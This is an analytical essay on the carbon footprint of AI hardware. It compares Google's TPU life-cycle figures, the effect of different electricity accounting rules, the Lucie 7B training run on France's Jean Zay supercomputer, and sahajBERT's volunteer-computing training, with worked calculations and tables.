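To estimate manufacturing emissions, Google's researchers listed the components of each machine and took some machines apart where the records had gaps. Suppliers provided data on metal parts, such as the materials and the share scrapped. For the chips, the researchers used the same imec tool as Nvidia, but entered Google's own die sizes and yields and the share of fluorinated gases that each supplier destroys. Google keeps several of these values secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

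The v5e illustrates how the parts add up. A board with four TPUs accounts for 747 kg of CO2e and the host for 782 kg, and each machine has two such boards:

> 2 × 747 kg + 782 kg = 2,276 kg per machine

Transport adds 471 kg because chips and circuit boards cross the ocean by air. The total, divided among eight TPUs, is about 344 kg per chip. Google also assigns each chip a share of the data-centre building's emissions, which it spreads over 20 years and divides according to electricity use. This brings the v5e's embodied emissions to 402 kg per chip.

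Electricity use comes from measurements across Google's whole fleet. The power supplies record average power every five minutes, and Schneider and colleagues averaged a month of these readings for each type of machine. They then assumed that the machines would run at that power for six years, with a PUE of 1.10. For one TPU v4 and its share of the host, the calculation is:

> 0.292 kW × 52,560 hours × 1.10 ≈ 16,900 kWh
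>
> 16,900 kWh × 0.366 kg/kWh ≈ 6,190 kg

An estimate based on thermal design power would have been two to three times too high for a whole machine. This error is much larger than the one found in measurements of H100 servers, probably because Google's average includes idle or lightly loaded machines.

The table gives the results for each chip in kilograms of CO2e.

| | v4i | v5e | v6e | v4 | v5p |
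| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First deployed | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2020 | 2023 |
| TPU, manufacture and transport | 208 | 238 | 323 | 366 | 585 |
| Share of host, manufacture and transport | 119 | 106 | 260 | 210 | 299 |
| Share of building | 59 | 59 | 109 | 117 | 218 |
| Total embodied | 386 | 402 | 692 | 693 | 1,101 |
| Electricity, market-based | 1,166 | 1,154 | 2,141 | 2,301 | 4,288 |
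| Electricity, location-based | 3,137 | 3,104 | 5,759 | 6,187 | 11,532 |

Even the smallest figure for a TPU is above the 164 kg Nvidia gives for an H100, although Nvidia's figure leaves out delivery. Memory accounts for about 38% of manufacturing emissions on average. The host's share more than doubled from v5e to v6e, mainly because Google tripled the host's memory to 1,536 gigabytes. More memory doesn't always raise emissions in proportion. The v5p has three times as much high-bandwidth memory as the v4, but making it caused only 95% more emissions, because a newer type of memory stores more data on the same area of silicon.

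Schneider and colleagues summarise electricity's share of the total as about 70% with market-based accounting and 90% with location-based accounting. The table gives ranges of 74 to 80% and 89 to 91%, so the 70% figure is slightly low.

All these figures leave out racks, network equipment and any separate computers or storage. A large training run needs a fast network between thousands of chips, so its full footprint is higher. The assessment also leaves out power lost in transmission and the emissions from building power stations.

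The assumption that nothing changes for six years probably matters more. If the grid becomes cleaner, running a chip will produce lower emissions in its later years than in its first. Older TPUs also tend to be used less than newer ones, so a chip may do less work towards the end of its life. That would reduce its electricity use somewhat and spread its manufacturing emissions over fewer calculations.

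### Compute carbon intensity and GPT-3

Nvidia divides a chip's manufacturing emissions by the work the chip could do at top speed. Schneider and colleagues instead divide its whole footprint by the work it actually does. They call the result compute carbon intensity (CCI) and give it in grams of CO2e per 10^18 floating-point operations:

> CCI = (embodied + operational emissions over the chip's life) ÷ (operations over its life ÷ 10^18)

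The TPU v4 has a CCI of 342 grams with market-based accounting, of which 79 grams are embodied and 263 come from electricity. Anyone who knows how many operations a training run takes can multiply the two numbers. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 314,000 times 10^18, so training it on TPU v4s would emit:

> 314,000 × 342 g ≈ 107 tonnes

About 25 of these tonnes are embodied and 82 come from electricity. With location-based accounting, electricity emits 709 grams per 10^18 operations instead of 263:

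> 314,000 × (79 + 709) g ≈ 247 tonnes

The embodied part is still 25 tonnes, but its share of the total falls from 23% to 10%. The run would take about 606 megawatt-hours, less than half the 1,287 that GPT-3 used on Nvidia's V100s.

CCI assigns idle time to the jobs that run on the chips, because it divides a chip's whole footprint by the work it did. The published figures imply that the average TPU v4 performs 46 trillion operations per second, about 17% of its peak speed. The other four chips average between about 10% and 22%. A well-run training job can do better. At 40% of peak speed, GPT-3 would need about 793,000 chip-hours on TPU v4s. Spreading the chip's 693 kg evenly over six years gives 13 grams per hour, so the job's embodied emissions would be 10 tonnes, compared with 25 tonnes under CCI. The CCI figure is higher because it in effect includes some of the time that other chips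 sit idle. Google needs some spare chips to run its service, so it is fair to assign part of that idle time to the job, but CCI does not give a developer a lower figure for keeping chips busy.

Schneider and colleagues ran two medium-sized training jobs on both the v5e and the v6e to test how well CCI predicts the emissions of real jobs. One job fine-tuned a model on worked examples, and the other used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences guide the training.

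| Chip | Fleet average (g per 10^18 operations) | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v5e | 398 | 249 | 310 |
| v6e | 156 | 142 | 184 |

An estimate based on the fleet average would have been between 15% too low and 60% too high, depending on the job and chip. That is about as accurate as the best outside estimates of training runs.

The fine-tuning job also shows a weakness in CCI. Moving it from the v5e to the v6e cut CCI by 43% but emissions per training step by only 27%, which implies that the v6e performed about 29% more operations per step. A chip can therefore have a better CCI partly because it does more arithmetic for the same task, which doesn't benefit the user. CCI also counts operations on short, imprecise numbers the same as those on longer numbers, even though they use less energy.

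Newer chips tend to be busier, which would make them look better than older generations even if the hardware had not improved. Schneider and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the readings so that each chip counts equally at a given level of use. If 30% of the readings at that level come from v4s and 70% from v5ps, each v4 reading counts 3.3 times and each v5p reading 1.4 times. With this correction, the v6e's emissions per operation are 66% lower than the v4i's, rather than 74% lower, which is still a threefold reduction.

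### One chip under three accounting rules

In 2023, the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 366 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Google's contracts for clean power lowered its market-based emission factor to 135 grams. The market-based rules use yearly totals and treat the United States and Canada as a single market, so a solar farm in Arizona can offset electricity used in Ohio on a winter night.

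With hourly matching, which treats the continental United States as 66 separate grids, Google's factor is 212 grams. A surplus in one hour doesn't offset a shortfall in another.

The table applies each factor to one TPU v6e, which uses about 15,700 kilowatt-hours over six years, and to training GPT-3 on TPU v4s. The last row uses the average hourly factor for the regions where at least 90% of Google's electricity is carbon-free.

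| Accounting rule | Factor (g/kWh) | v6e, electricity (kg) | v6e, total (kg) | Embodied share | GPT-3 on v4 (t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location-based | 366 | 5,759 | 6,451 | 11% | 247 |
| Hourly matching | 212 | 3,305 | 3,997 | 17% | 153 |
| Market-based | 135 | 2,141 | 2,833 | 24% | 107 |
| Hourly matching, cleanest regions | 31 | 509 | 1,201 | 58% | 44 |

The machines, electricity and power stations are the same in the first three rows. Google could report either 107 or 247 tonnes for the same training run without breaking any rule, as long as it named the method. Only the last row involves a physical change, because the chips would run in places with more clean power.

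Schneider and colleagues also consider what would happen if the chip factories ran on 90% carbon-free electricity. They assume that electricity causes half of manufacturing emissions, as it does for TSMC, and calculate that manufacturing emissions would fall by 47%. Embodied and operational emissions would then be about equal. This scenario is further from being achieved than the one in the last row of the table, because most of the factories are in Asian countries where Google's share of carbon-free power is much lower.

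It isn't yet clear which of these factors companies will have to use. Patterson reported for SIGARCH that hourly matching did best of five options in a poll at a meeting of a Greenhouse Gas Protocol working group. It then received little support in the public consultation. If the new standard still required hourly matching, Google's market-based factor for 2023 would rise by 57%, from 135 to 212 grams, even though its data centres' emissions would not change.

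Google would probably compare well with its competitors under such a rule. According to Patterson, who works at Google and co-wrote the TPU study, certificates bought separately from the electricity covered 58% of Amazon's energy in 2023, 53% of Microsoft's and none of Google's. Google therefore has an interest in the outcome, though Patterson also cites several academic studies in which hourly matching does more to clean up the grid.

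### Why company reports point to manufacturing

Gupta and colleagues relied largely on companies' annual environmental reports because they had no life-cycle assessment of a data-centre chip. Google reported 14 million tonnes of scope 3 emissions, which include its supply chain, and 684,000 tonnes from purchased electricity in 2018. Facebook reported 5.8 million and 252,000 tonnes for 2019. At both companies, scope 3 emissions were more than 20 times those from purchased electricity.

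Those ratios exaggerate the role of hardware, because scope 3 also includes business travel, commuting and much else. Construction and hardware manufacturing made up at most 48% of Facebook's scope 3 emissions, or about 2.8 million tonnes, which is still eleven times its emissions from electricity. Gupta and colleagues had no such breakdown for Google. Google's scope 3 emissions had also risen fivefold in a single year, while its data centres' energy use grew by 30%. They attribute the rise in scope 3 emissions mostly to Google starting to disclose hardware manufacturing.

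Patterson attributes the conflict between the two studies to differences in how they account for electricity, how they account for manufacturing, and their mix of machines. Simple arithmetic suggests that the difference in accounting for electricity matters most.

Google's and Facebook's figures for electricity emissions were both market-based, and Facebook had bought so much wind and solar power that its figure was small. The effect of such purchases varies widely by company. In 2023, they reduced Google's reported emissions from 9.3 to 3.4 million tonnes, Microsoft's from 8.1 to 0.4 million, and Apple's from 1.2 million to about 3,000 tonnes. If a TPU v6e belonged to a company whose purchases had the same effect as Microsoft's, its electricity would account for about 280 kg of emissions over six years instead of 2,141 kg. Embodied emissions would then make up 71% of its footprint, even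 in a life-cycle assessment.

Patterson puts much of the blame on certificates sold without electricity, but these covered only 9% of Apple's energy, so they can't explain its figure. When a company matches its electricity use with clean power over a whole year and a whole continent, its reported emissions can be close to zero even if it buys the clean electricity and not just certificates.

In the year of purchase, an annual report also includes six times as much of the emissions from manufacturing a TPU as a life-cycle assessment does. For buildings, it includes twenty times as much in the first year.

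This isn't enough to reverse the result for Facebook. Its AI hardware had roughly quadrupled in less than two years, or about doubled every year. At that rate, spreading manufacturing emissions over six years would divide the year's figure by about three. Even if this applied to all of Facebook's construction and hardware, their emissions would still be about 0.9 million tonnes, nearly four times its market-based emissions from electricity. Treating more of the total as long-lived buildings would lower the figure further, but the comparison changes clearly only when Facebook's electricity is counted at the local grid's carbon intensity.

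The mix of machines explains some of the remaining difference. Ordinary servers and storage draw much less power than AI chips, so manufacturing makes up more of their footprint. Gupta and colleagues also examined data that Intel and AMD reported for their products over three years of use. On the US grid, use accounted for about 60% of the emissions for Intel and 45% for AMD. With solar or wind power instead, manufacturing's share rose above 80%.

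Although their conclusions differ, both studies find that manufacturing dominates when electricity is very clean. They disagree on whether a contract for clean power makes a data centre's electricity clean. Google's reported figures have also moved closer to those in the TPU study. Its market-based emissions from electricity were five times as high in 2023 as in 2018, and hardware manufacturing made up about 32% of its corporate total, close to the roughly 25% that Schneider and colleagues found for TPUs.

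### Manufacturing in a growing fleet

The difference between annual reports and life-cycle assessments depends on how fast a company is buying hardware. If a company has bought 1,000 TPU v6es every year and keeps each chip for six years, it has 6,000 chips. For each year of use, a life-cycle assessment counts a sixth of each chip's 692 kg of embodied emissions. That comes to 692 tonnes a year, the same amount that the annual report includes for the 1,000 new chips.

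If purchases have doubled every year, the company has only 1,969 chips, more than half of them new. The life-cycle method then assigns 227 tonnes of embodied emissions to the year, while the annual report still includes 692 tonnes. The table shows the embodied share of the company's emissions for that year. For simplicity, it treats the chips' share of the building like the hardware.

| Annual growth in purchases | Chips in use | Life-cycle share, market-based | Annual report, market-based | Annual report, location-based |
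| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6,000 | 24% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 2,737 | 24% | 41% | 21% |
| 100% | 1,969 | 24% | 50% | 27% |

The life-cycle share stays the same because it describes an average year in the life of one chip. It is therefore the right figure for a training run, whose share of manufacturing emissions should not depend on how many other chips the company bought that year. But manufacturing emissions occur when the chips are made. The annual reports therefore give a more accurate picture of manufacturing's contribution to an expanding industry's current emissions, provided that their electricity figures are location-based.

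*Code, carbon, kilowatts* (2026), by the insurer Allianz, estimates that the world's data centres emitted 286 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Electricity caused 218 million tonnes, and hardware manufacturing and construction caused 66 million, or 23%. That share is about twice the location-based share for a TPU in the life-cycle assessment. Rapid purchasing and the many ordinary servers in the total would both push the share up.

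Projections for AI data centres often leave out manufacturing. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* that emissions from running these data centres will rise from 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 to 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies, or about 22% a year. If hardware purchases grew at the same rate, manufacturing emissions in any year would be about 1.55 times the amount a life-cycle assessment assigns to that year. With the TPU v6e's ratio of embodied to location-based emissions, manufacturing would add very roughly 13 million tonnes in 2030.

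Xie and colleagues project 48.3 million tonnes for 2030, instead of 68.7 million, if grids decarbonise fast enough to reach net zero by 2050. The 13 million tonnes for manufacturing would then be about 21% of the combined total instead of 16%, unless the factories' grids became cleaner too. Fossil-fuel generators at the data centres would offset part of the cut in electricity emissions and reduce manufacturing's share.

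### Ironwood

Google applied the same method to its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in April 2026. Huang and Patterson (2026) report in *AI infrastructure efficiency* that Ironwood emits 3.7 times less carbon per operation than the v5p. The v5p had improved on the v4 by a factor of only 1.2.

Each Ironwood chip performs about five times as many operations as a v5p. If emissions per operation fell by a factor of 3.7, emissions per chip must have risen by about a third. A developer who trains the same model on Ironwood therefore emits less, but one who rents the same number of chips for the same time to train a larger model emits more.

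Huang and Patterson use market-based accounting. With location-based accounting, Ironwood's electricity emits 195 grams per 10^18 operations, and the embodied share of its footprint is 8% instead of 23%. The improvement over the v5p is about the same with either method, because both chips benefit equally from Google's clean-power contracts.

The size of Ironwood's improvement over the v5p depends on which v5p figure is used. The 2025 study put the v5p's location-based electricity emissions at 605 grams per 10^18 operations, whereas the new post gives 712. The v4's figure rose from 709 to 793. The chips had not changed, so the increase must come from how Google used them, the emission factor or the statistical weighting, which now includes Ironwood. Compared with the older v5p figure, Ironwood's electricity emissions per operation are 3.1 times lower.

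Over the same 15 months, the v5e's total CCI fell by 43% to 228 grams, mainly because average utilisation rose by 72%, and the v6e's fell by 20% to 125 grams. More intensive use of existing v5e hardware thus achieved a reduction as large as those that often require a new generation of chips. A CCI from a single month can therefore soon be out of date.

Huang and Patterson credit some of the gains to software. They cite 8-bit arithmetic, which reduces the energy per operation, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But mixture-of-experts models save emissions by needing fewer operations, which by Schneider and colleagues' own reasoning lowers a model's footprint and ideally leaves CCI unchanged.

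Google notes that the results use one month of power readings and its average carbon intensity for 2024, and that they again leave out racks, network equipment and storage. They are also fleet averages, and Google warns that the CCI of a particular job may differ with its location. A developer who knows where a model was trained can correct for this by using the local grid's carbon intensity.

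## Lucie 7B on the Jean Zay supercomputer: manufacturing on a low-carbon grid

Lucie 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, shows how much manufacturing matters when a real training run uses low-carbon electricity. The OpenLLM-France consortium trained it for about three months on Nvidia H100 GPUs in Jean Zay, the French supercomputer where BLOOM was trained earlier on older chips. The French grid is about as clean as Google's electricity in the regions where that electricity is cleanest, which emits about 31 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. In those regions, embodied emissions make up more than half of a TPU's footprint.

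In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré estimate the footprint at 21.1 tonnes, including manufacturing. They started from the H100 partition, the part of Jean Zay that contains 1,456 of these GPUs, and divided its yearly emissions by the GPU-hours its users consume:

> 417.5 tonnes ÷ 11.39 million GPU-hours = 36.7 g per GPU-hour
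>
> 574,564 GPU-hours × 36.7 g = 21.1 tonnes

Electricity accounts for 11.3 of the 21.1 tonnes. The total covers only the documented training campaign and excludes failed runs, earlier experiments, the building and the staff. Splitting the training text into tokens on ordinary processors added 15 kg.

### What the manufacturing figure contains

Léobet and colleagues report that manufacturing causes 46% of the partition's yearly emissions and operation causes 54%. They estimated the manufacturing emissions of four subsystems and spread each subsystem's emissions over its own lifetime. The power chain is the equipment that distributes electricity and keeps the supply steady during a power cut.

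| Subsystem | Manufacture (t CO2e) | Lifetime (years) | Per year (t CO2e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Power chain | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Cooling | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Total | 2,169 | | 176.2 |

The GPUs account for a small part of the manufacturing emissions. At Nvidia's figure of 164 kg each, they total 239 tonnes, compared with 430 tonnes for the solid-state storage. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, gives 60 to 150 kg each for eight other graphics cards, so 164 kg is plausible for a large one. Doubling that figure would raise the partition's yearly emissions by only 6%.

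Léobet and colleagues publish a yearly manufacturing total of 194.2 tonnes, which includes 18 tonnes from refrigerant that leaks out of the cooling system and diesel for the emergency generator. Those emissions come from running the machine. Excluding them reduces the manufacturing total to 176.2 tonnes and its share from 46% to 42%. The refrigerant figure is also too low, because 14 kg a year of a gas that warms the climate 1,430 times as much as CO2 is equivalent to 20 tonnes of CO2, not the 15 in the report. Correcting it would add about 1% to the overall total.

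The manufacturing emissions for the power chain and the cooling system are more uncertain. Léobet and colleagues reused values from 2020, before the H100 partition existed, so the values probably cover the equipment for all of Jean Zay. The partition uses 47% of the supercomputer's electricity. If it were assigned only 47% of the emissions from making this equipment, manufacturing would come to about 154 tonnes a year, or 39% of the total.

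Accounting for other omissions would raise the figure. The study follows the method of Labos 1point5, a French collective that measures the footprint of research. In a talk on this method, *Choix et limites des méthodes d'estimation de l'empreinte carbone*, Guennebaud (2026) notes that manufacturing data usually leave out factory construction, research and development, and business travel. He tentatively suggests that these might add about 40%, which would raise manufacturing's share to about half.

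### When manufacturing equals electricity

The H100 partition uses 10,299 megawatt-hours a year, including cooling and power losses. Dividing the manufacturing emissions by this gives the grid intensity at which the two are equal:

> 176.2 tonnes ÷ 10,299 MWh = 17.1 g per kWh

On any grid with a carbon intensity above this threshold, electricity emits more than manufacturing. Léobet and colleagues used the French average for 2024, 21.7 grams, which put the partition only slightly above the threshold. According to *BE 2025*, an annual review by the French grid operator RTE, the average fell to 19.6 grams in 2025, and the grid's intensity was below 15 grams for almost half of the year. During those hours, the partition's electricity emitted less than its share of manufacturing emissions.

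But these averages count only power stations' direct emissions, so nuclear, wind and solar power count as zero. RTE's *Bilan électrique 2024* (2025) also gives a life-cycle figure of 30.2 grams, which includes building the power stations and supplying their fuel. That figure suits a life-cycle assessment better. Léobet and colleagues count the emissions from making a cooling system but not those from making a wind turbine, which exaggerates manufacturing's share of the footprint.

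Nos Gestes Climat's *Carbon footprint of the French electricity mix* gives an even higher value, 46.1 grams. This figure covers the electricity consumed in France, includes upstream emissions and is an average for 2022 to 2025. The table applies each factor to the partition and to Lucie, and includes the Texas grid that powered Olmo 3 for comparison.

| Electricity factor | g/kWh | Partition (t CO2e per year) | Manufacturing's share | Lucie 7B (t CO2e) |
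| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France 2025, direct | 19.6 | 396 | 44% | 20.0 |
| France 2024, direct (used in the study) | 21.7 | 418 | 42% | 21.1 |
| France 2024, life cycle | 30.2 | 505 | 35% | 25.5 |
| France 2022–2025, consumption and upstream | 46.1 | 669 | 26% | 33.7 |
| Texas, Olmo 3 | 332 | 3,613 | 5% | 182 |

The most defensible figures for 2024 are therefore about 25 tonnes for Lucie, with manufacturing making up about 35% of the total. In Texas, the same work on the same machines would have emitted more than seven times as much, and manufacturing would have made up only 5%.

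Lucie's footprint is small because of the grid, not because the training was efficient. The run used about 520 megawatt-hours, which would have emitted about 200 tonnes at the US average of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour. At six operations per parameter per token, training 7 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, so the GPUs averaged roughly 5% of their peak speed. At 20%, the run would have needed less than a quarter of the GPU-hours, and the footprint calculated by the same method would have been about 5 tonnes. Léobet and colleagues mention that Meta reported about 31 tonnes, from electricity alone, for Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size.

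An average factor also doesn't measure how much the run increased emissions. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and RTE estimates that this avoided almost 20 million tonnes of emissions in neighbouring countries, or roughly 225 grams per kilowatt-hour exported. If Jean Zay's consumption reduced exports by the same amount, training Lucie led to well over 100 tonnes of emissions abroad. This figure is only good to an order of magnitude, because RTE's estimate compares average intensities and doesn't identify which power stations would have run. It still suggests that electricity matters far more than manufacturing when deciding whether to train a model, even in France.

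### Halving the lifetime

Léobet and colleagues assume that the computing hardware lasts ten years, much longer than the four years that Morrison and colleagues assumed. Migale (2025), the footprint report of a computing service at the French agricultural research institute INRAE, uses six years for its servers. Léobet and colleagues base their figure on practice at Jean Zay, where GPUs spend five or six years in intensive use and then several more in less demanding work. They acknowledge that they did not test how much this assumption affects their results.

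The next table varies only the lifetime of the computing hardware. The shares use the study's grid carbon intensities of 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour for France and 332 grams for Texas.

| Lifetime (years) | Manufacturing (t CO2e per year) | Share in France | Share in Texas | Equal at (g/kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 176 | 42% | 5% | 17 |
| 5 | 251 | 51% | 7% | 24 |
| 3 | 351 | 59% | 9% | 34 |

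Halving the lifetime adds 74.8 tonnes a year on either grid. In France, this raises the partition's total by 18% and Lucie's footprint from 21.1 to 24.8 tonnes. In Texas, it raises both by only 2%, because electricity emissions are much higher there. In France, whether manufacturing or electricity is the larger source therefore depends on the assumed lifetime.

If IDRIS, which operates Jean Zay, replaced the computing hardware with more efficient machines every five years instead of every ten, the new machines would have to save about 3,450 megawatt-hours a year to make up for the additional 74.8 tonnes. That is a third of the partition's consumption. In Texas, a saving of 225 megawatt-hours, or 2%, would be enough.

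Even if the machines last ten years, the study's figure understates Lucie's share of the manufacturing emissions, because it assigns the same amount to each year although the GPUs will do less work in the last four. If those years each delivered half as much computing as the earlier ones, the hardware would provide the equivalent of eight full years. The emissions from making the computing hardware would then be 25% higher per GPU-hour. Users in the last four years would have to report about 187 of the 748 tonnes, and nobody would report those emissions if these users assumed that old machines had no manufacturing emissions left to count.

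### Why the A100 teardown gave a different answer

Falk and colleagues, who dismantled Nvidia A100s to see what they contained, found that electricity caused 87% of the climate impact of a card run on the French grid. The other 13% came from manufacturing, transport and disposal, whereas manufacturing alone accounted for 42% at Jean Zay. The results differ because the two groups used different grid factors, lifetimes and system boundaries.

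Their result follows from 400 watts of continuous use over three years and the 90 grams per kilowatt-hour that their database gives for French electricity:

> 0.4 kW × 26,280 hours × 90 g/kWh = 946 kg
>
> 946 kg ÷ (946 kg + 141 kg) = 87%

The next table changes one assumption at a time until the calculation matches Jean Zay. The ratio is hardware emissions divided by electricity emissions. Each change multiplies this ratio by a fixed factor, so the order of the changes does not affect the size of their effects. The shares leave out refrigerant and diesel to keep the comparison simple, so the last share is 44% rather than 42%.

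| Assumption changed | Effect on the ratio | Hardware's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (A100 card) | | 13% |
| Grid at 21.7 g/kWh instead of 90 | × 4.1 | 38% |
| Lifetime of ten years instead of three | × 0.3 | 16% |
| Whole facility instead of the card | × 4.3 | 44% |

The grid factor and the boundary each widen the gap by a factor of about four. The assumed hardware lifetime narrows it, because Falk and colleagues used a shorter one, which raises the hardware's share. If both groups had assumed three years for the computing hardware, their results would have been further apart.

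Counting the whole facility instead of only the card has such a large effect because it raises manufacturing emissions by a much larger factor than electricity use. Electricity use per GPU-hour slightly more than doubles, from 0.4 to 0.9 kilowatt-hours. Hardware emissions per GPU-hour, spread over ten years, increase almost tenfold, from 1.6 to 15.5 grams, because the facility also needs servers, storage, cooling and a power chain. The move to the facility also includes the change from an A100 to an H100 and the partition's idle hours, but these matter less.

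The grid factors differ partly because the grid's emissions changed. Falk and colleagues modelled 2022, when problems at French power stations forced the country to burn more fossil fuel, and direct emissions from generation had fallen by about half by 2024. The rest of the difference comes from what each factor includes. Luccioni and colleagues used 57 grams for BLOOM, and Falk and colleagues think their own database gives 90 because it also accounts for network losses and imports.

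Each result is valid within its own boundary, but neither gives a general figure for manufacturing's share of training's carbon footprint in France. The teardown figure is too low for a supercomputer because it leaves out the other equipment a GPU needs to train a model. The Jean Zay figure is too high because, for electricity, it counts only direct emissions.

### Heat for the Saclay plateau

Cooling water enters Jean Zay at about 30°C and leaves at about 36°C, warm enough to help heat buildings. The supercomputer was already heating its own building and part of a neighbouring laboratory when its operator agreed in 2021 to supply the heating and cooling network of the new campus district nearby. EPA Paris-Saclay (2021), the public body developing the area, announced the agreement. Workers laid the connecting pipes in December 2023, according to CNRS's *The Jean-Zay supercomputer is recycling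 its heat*.

Medeiros (2023), who managed the heat-reuse project, expected it to deliver 4,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1,000 new homes. Léobet and colleagues now give about 6,500 megawatt-hours, enough for 1,500. They put this at 37% of the energy used, although 6,500 is 30% of the 21,864 megawatt-hours they report for the whole supercomputer. The method they follow excludes reused heat from the carbon total, so Lucie's 21.1 tonnes include no credit for it.

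A good argument for giving a credit is that the heat would otherwise escape into the air, and a home that receives it needs less heat from another source. Without a credit, a data centre that warms 1,500 homes has the same footprint as one that warms none, so its operator gets no recognition for building near people who need heat. The director of IDRIS told CNRS that Jean Zay's PUE would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2 if the calculation included the reused heat.

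But the size of the credit depends almost entirely on what the heat replaces. If the homes would otherwise use gas boilers that emit 220 grams per kilowatt-hour of heat, the H100 partition's share of the heat, allocated by electricity use, would avoid about 670 tonnes a year. That is more than the partition emits, so Lucie's footprint would be about minus 13 tonnes. If the homes would otherwise use heat pumps that deliver four units of heat for each unit of French electricity, the credit would be only 17 tonnes a year, and Lucie's footprint would be 20 tonnes.

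The smaller credit may be more accurate for the Saclay plateau, because the network also draws on geothermal energy. CNRS reports that recovered and renewable energy together cover 60% of the site's consumption, but doesn't say what supplies the heat when Jean Zay provides less. The credit also depends on the season, since up to 80% of the partition's energy becomes useful heat in winter, but homes need little heating in summer.

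Crediting the heat at the gas rate would also reward waste. Each additional kilowatt-hour of electricity would emit 22 grams and receive a credit of about 65 grams, so a program that kept the GPUs busy without producing anything would appear to reduce emissions. The credit could also cause double counting if the residents reported their heating as low-carbon.

The credit for the heat should therefore count in decisions about where to build a data centre, when planners can compare the whole system with and without the heat. A model's footprint is supposed to show the emissions from training it, so it should exclude the credit. Léobet and colleagues report the heat next to the carbon total without subtracting it, so readers can see the benefit and still compare Lucie with models trained elsewhere.

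## sahajBERT: whether volunteers' machines save manufacturing and cooling

Training on computers that people already own might avoid some of the emissions from making new ones. Scientists have borrowed such computers for decades, a practice called volunteer computing. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counts about 700,000 devices whose owners lend idle computing time to around 30 scientific projects. Most of these projects divide their work into independent jobs. Training a single model is harder because the computers have to combine their results repeatedly.

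Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* that volunteers could train a language model together over the internet. Thirty Bengali speakers and ten other collaborators trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, on 91 devices. The organisers added 16 cloud computers, each with an Nvidia T4 GPU. Training took 8 days, whereas eight Nvidia V100s would have needed about 14 days. On two tests of Bengali, sahajBERT roughly matched XLM-R, a multilingual model with 33 times as many parameters.

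The paper also argues that training of this kind could reduce emissions from manufacturing and cooling. Diskin and colleagues measured speed, cost and model quality, but not electricity use or emissions.

### How the volunteers trained one model

After each batch of examples, a training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. The volunteers' computers, called peers, shared this work as follows:

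1. Each peer downloads the current parameters and begins to stream training text.
2. It works through examples at its own speed and adds up the gradients.
3. It reports its progress in a table that the peers store jointly, so no central server has to keep count.
4. When the peers have together processed 4,096 examples, they average their gradients. Each averaging peer takes one slice of the list, receives that slice from all the others and sends back the average.
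5. Every peer makes the same change to its parameters, and the next batch begins.

Suppose three peers process 40, 20 and 4 examples per second. Together they fill a batch of 4,096 examples in 64 seconds, and the slowest contributes 256 of them. If the second peer leaves before the batch starts, the other two need 93 seconds, but the batch is the same size. Volunteers can therefore come and go without changing how the model learns. In the sahajBERT run, 15 to 35 devices were usually active at a time.

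The peers calculate the next gradients while they exchange the previous ones, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

> updates per second = the smaller of (examples processed per second ÷ batch size) and (averaged gradient values the slowest peer receives per second ÷ number of parameters)

A program regularly solves an optimisation problem to give each peer a role that suits its processor and connection. For example, a computer with a fast connection but no GPU can spend all its time averaging gradients. SahajBERT also suits slow connections because its design, ALBERT, uses the same parameters in every layer. It has only 17 million parameters, so its gradients are small compared with the amount of calculation.

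sahajBERT learned almost exactly as much per update on volunteers' machines as it did on the eight V100s. The two runs therefore needed about the same amount of useful arithmetic, so any difference in electricity use has to come from the machines and the network.

Slow connections can waste electricity by making GPUs wait. In a controlled test, Diskin and colleagues trained ALBERT on 16 T4s with fast connections, then slowed the connections to 50–200 megabits per second, which is typical of homes. Training took about 2.5 times as long. Allocating roles better and adding four helper computers without GPUs and eight GPUs that ran half the time raised the speed to 74% of the original. This setup used about 70% more GPU-hours than the original for the same work. The increase in electricity would be smaller, because a waiting GPU draws less than its full power.

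### The environmental argument

Diskin and colleagues make their environmental case in a one-paragraph appendix. They first argue that volunteers make better use of existing computers, which "helps minimize" the manufacturing emissions that most footprint tools leave out. In the paper's conclusion, they add that this can extend the useful life of old machines.

The paper's second argument is that scattered computers don't need the large cooling systems of a data centre, so running them may take less energy. The paper also warns that the extra network traffic may limit the gains. The average volunteer device exchanged about 7 GB an hour, and moving that data takes electricity.

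Both arguments are plausible, but the manufacturing argument holds only if somebody buys less hardware than they otherwise would, and the cooling argument holds only if the computers are outside data centres.

### Where sahajBERT's machines stood

Much of the hardware was in data centres. Hugging Face's call for volunteers, *Collaborative Training Experiment of an Albert Model for Bengali*, said a Google Colab account was "everything you need". Colab gives limited free access to Google's cloud GPUs. The message that opened the run linked to Colab and to Kaggle, a similar Google service, and promised later instructions for using personal GPUs. Diskin and colleagues don't report how many of the 91 devices were in homes.

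The organisers then trained a larger version, sahajBERT-XL, with 14 volunteers using free cloud GPUs and TPUs for 22 days. Home computers seem to have become more important later in the project. The call for a second run, *Collaborative Training Experiment Round 2 with Yandex and HuggingFace*, was for desktops with at least 6 GB of GPU memory and an upload speed of 30 megabits per second.

A free cloud GPU may still be a machine that would otherwise stand idle. The organisers' T4s were probably spare capacity too, because they were preemptible, meaning the cloud company could take them back at any time. But the eight V100s in the comparison also already existed. Manufacturing emissions fall only if someone buys fewer machines or keeps existing ones for longer, and a single eight-day run is unlikely to change either.

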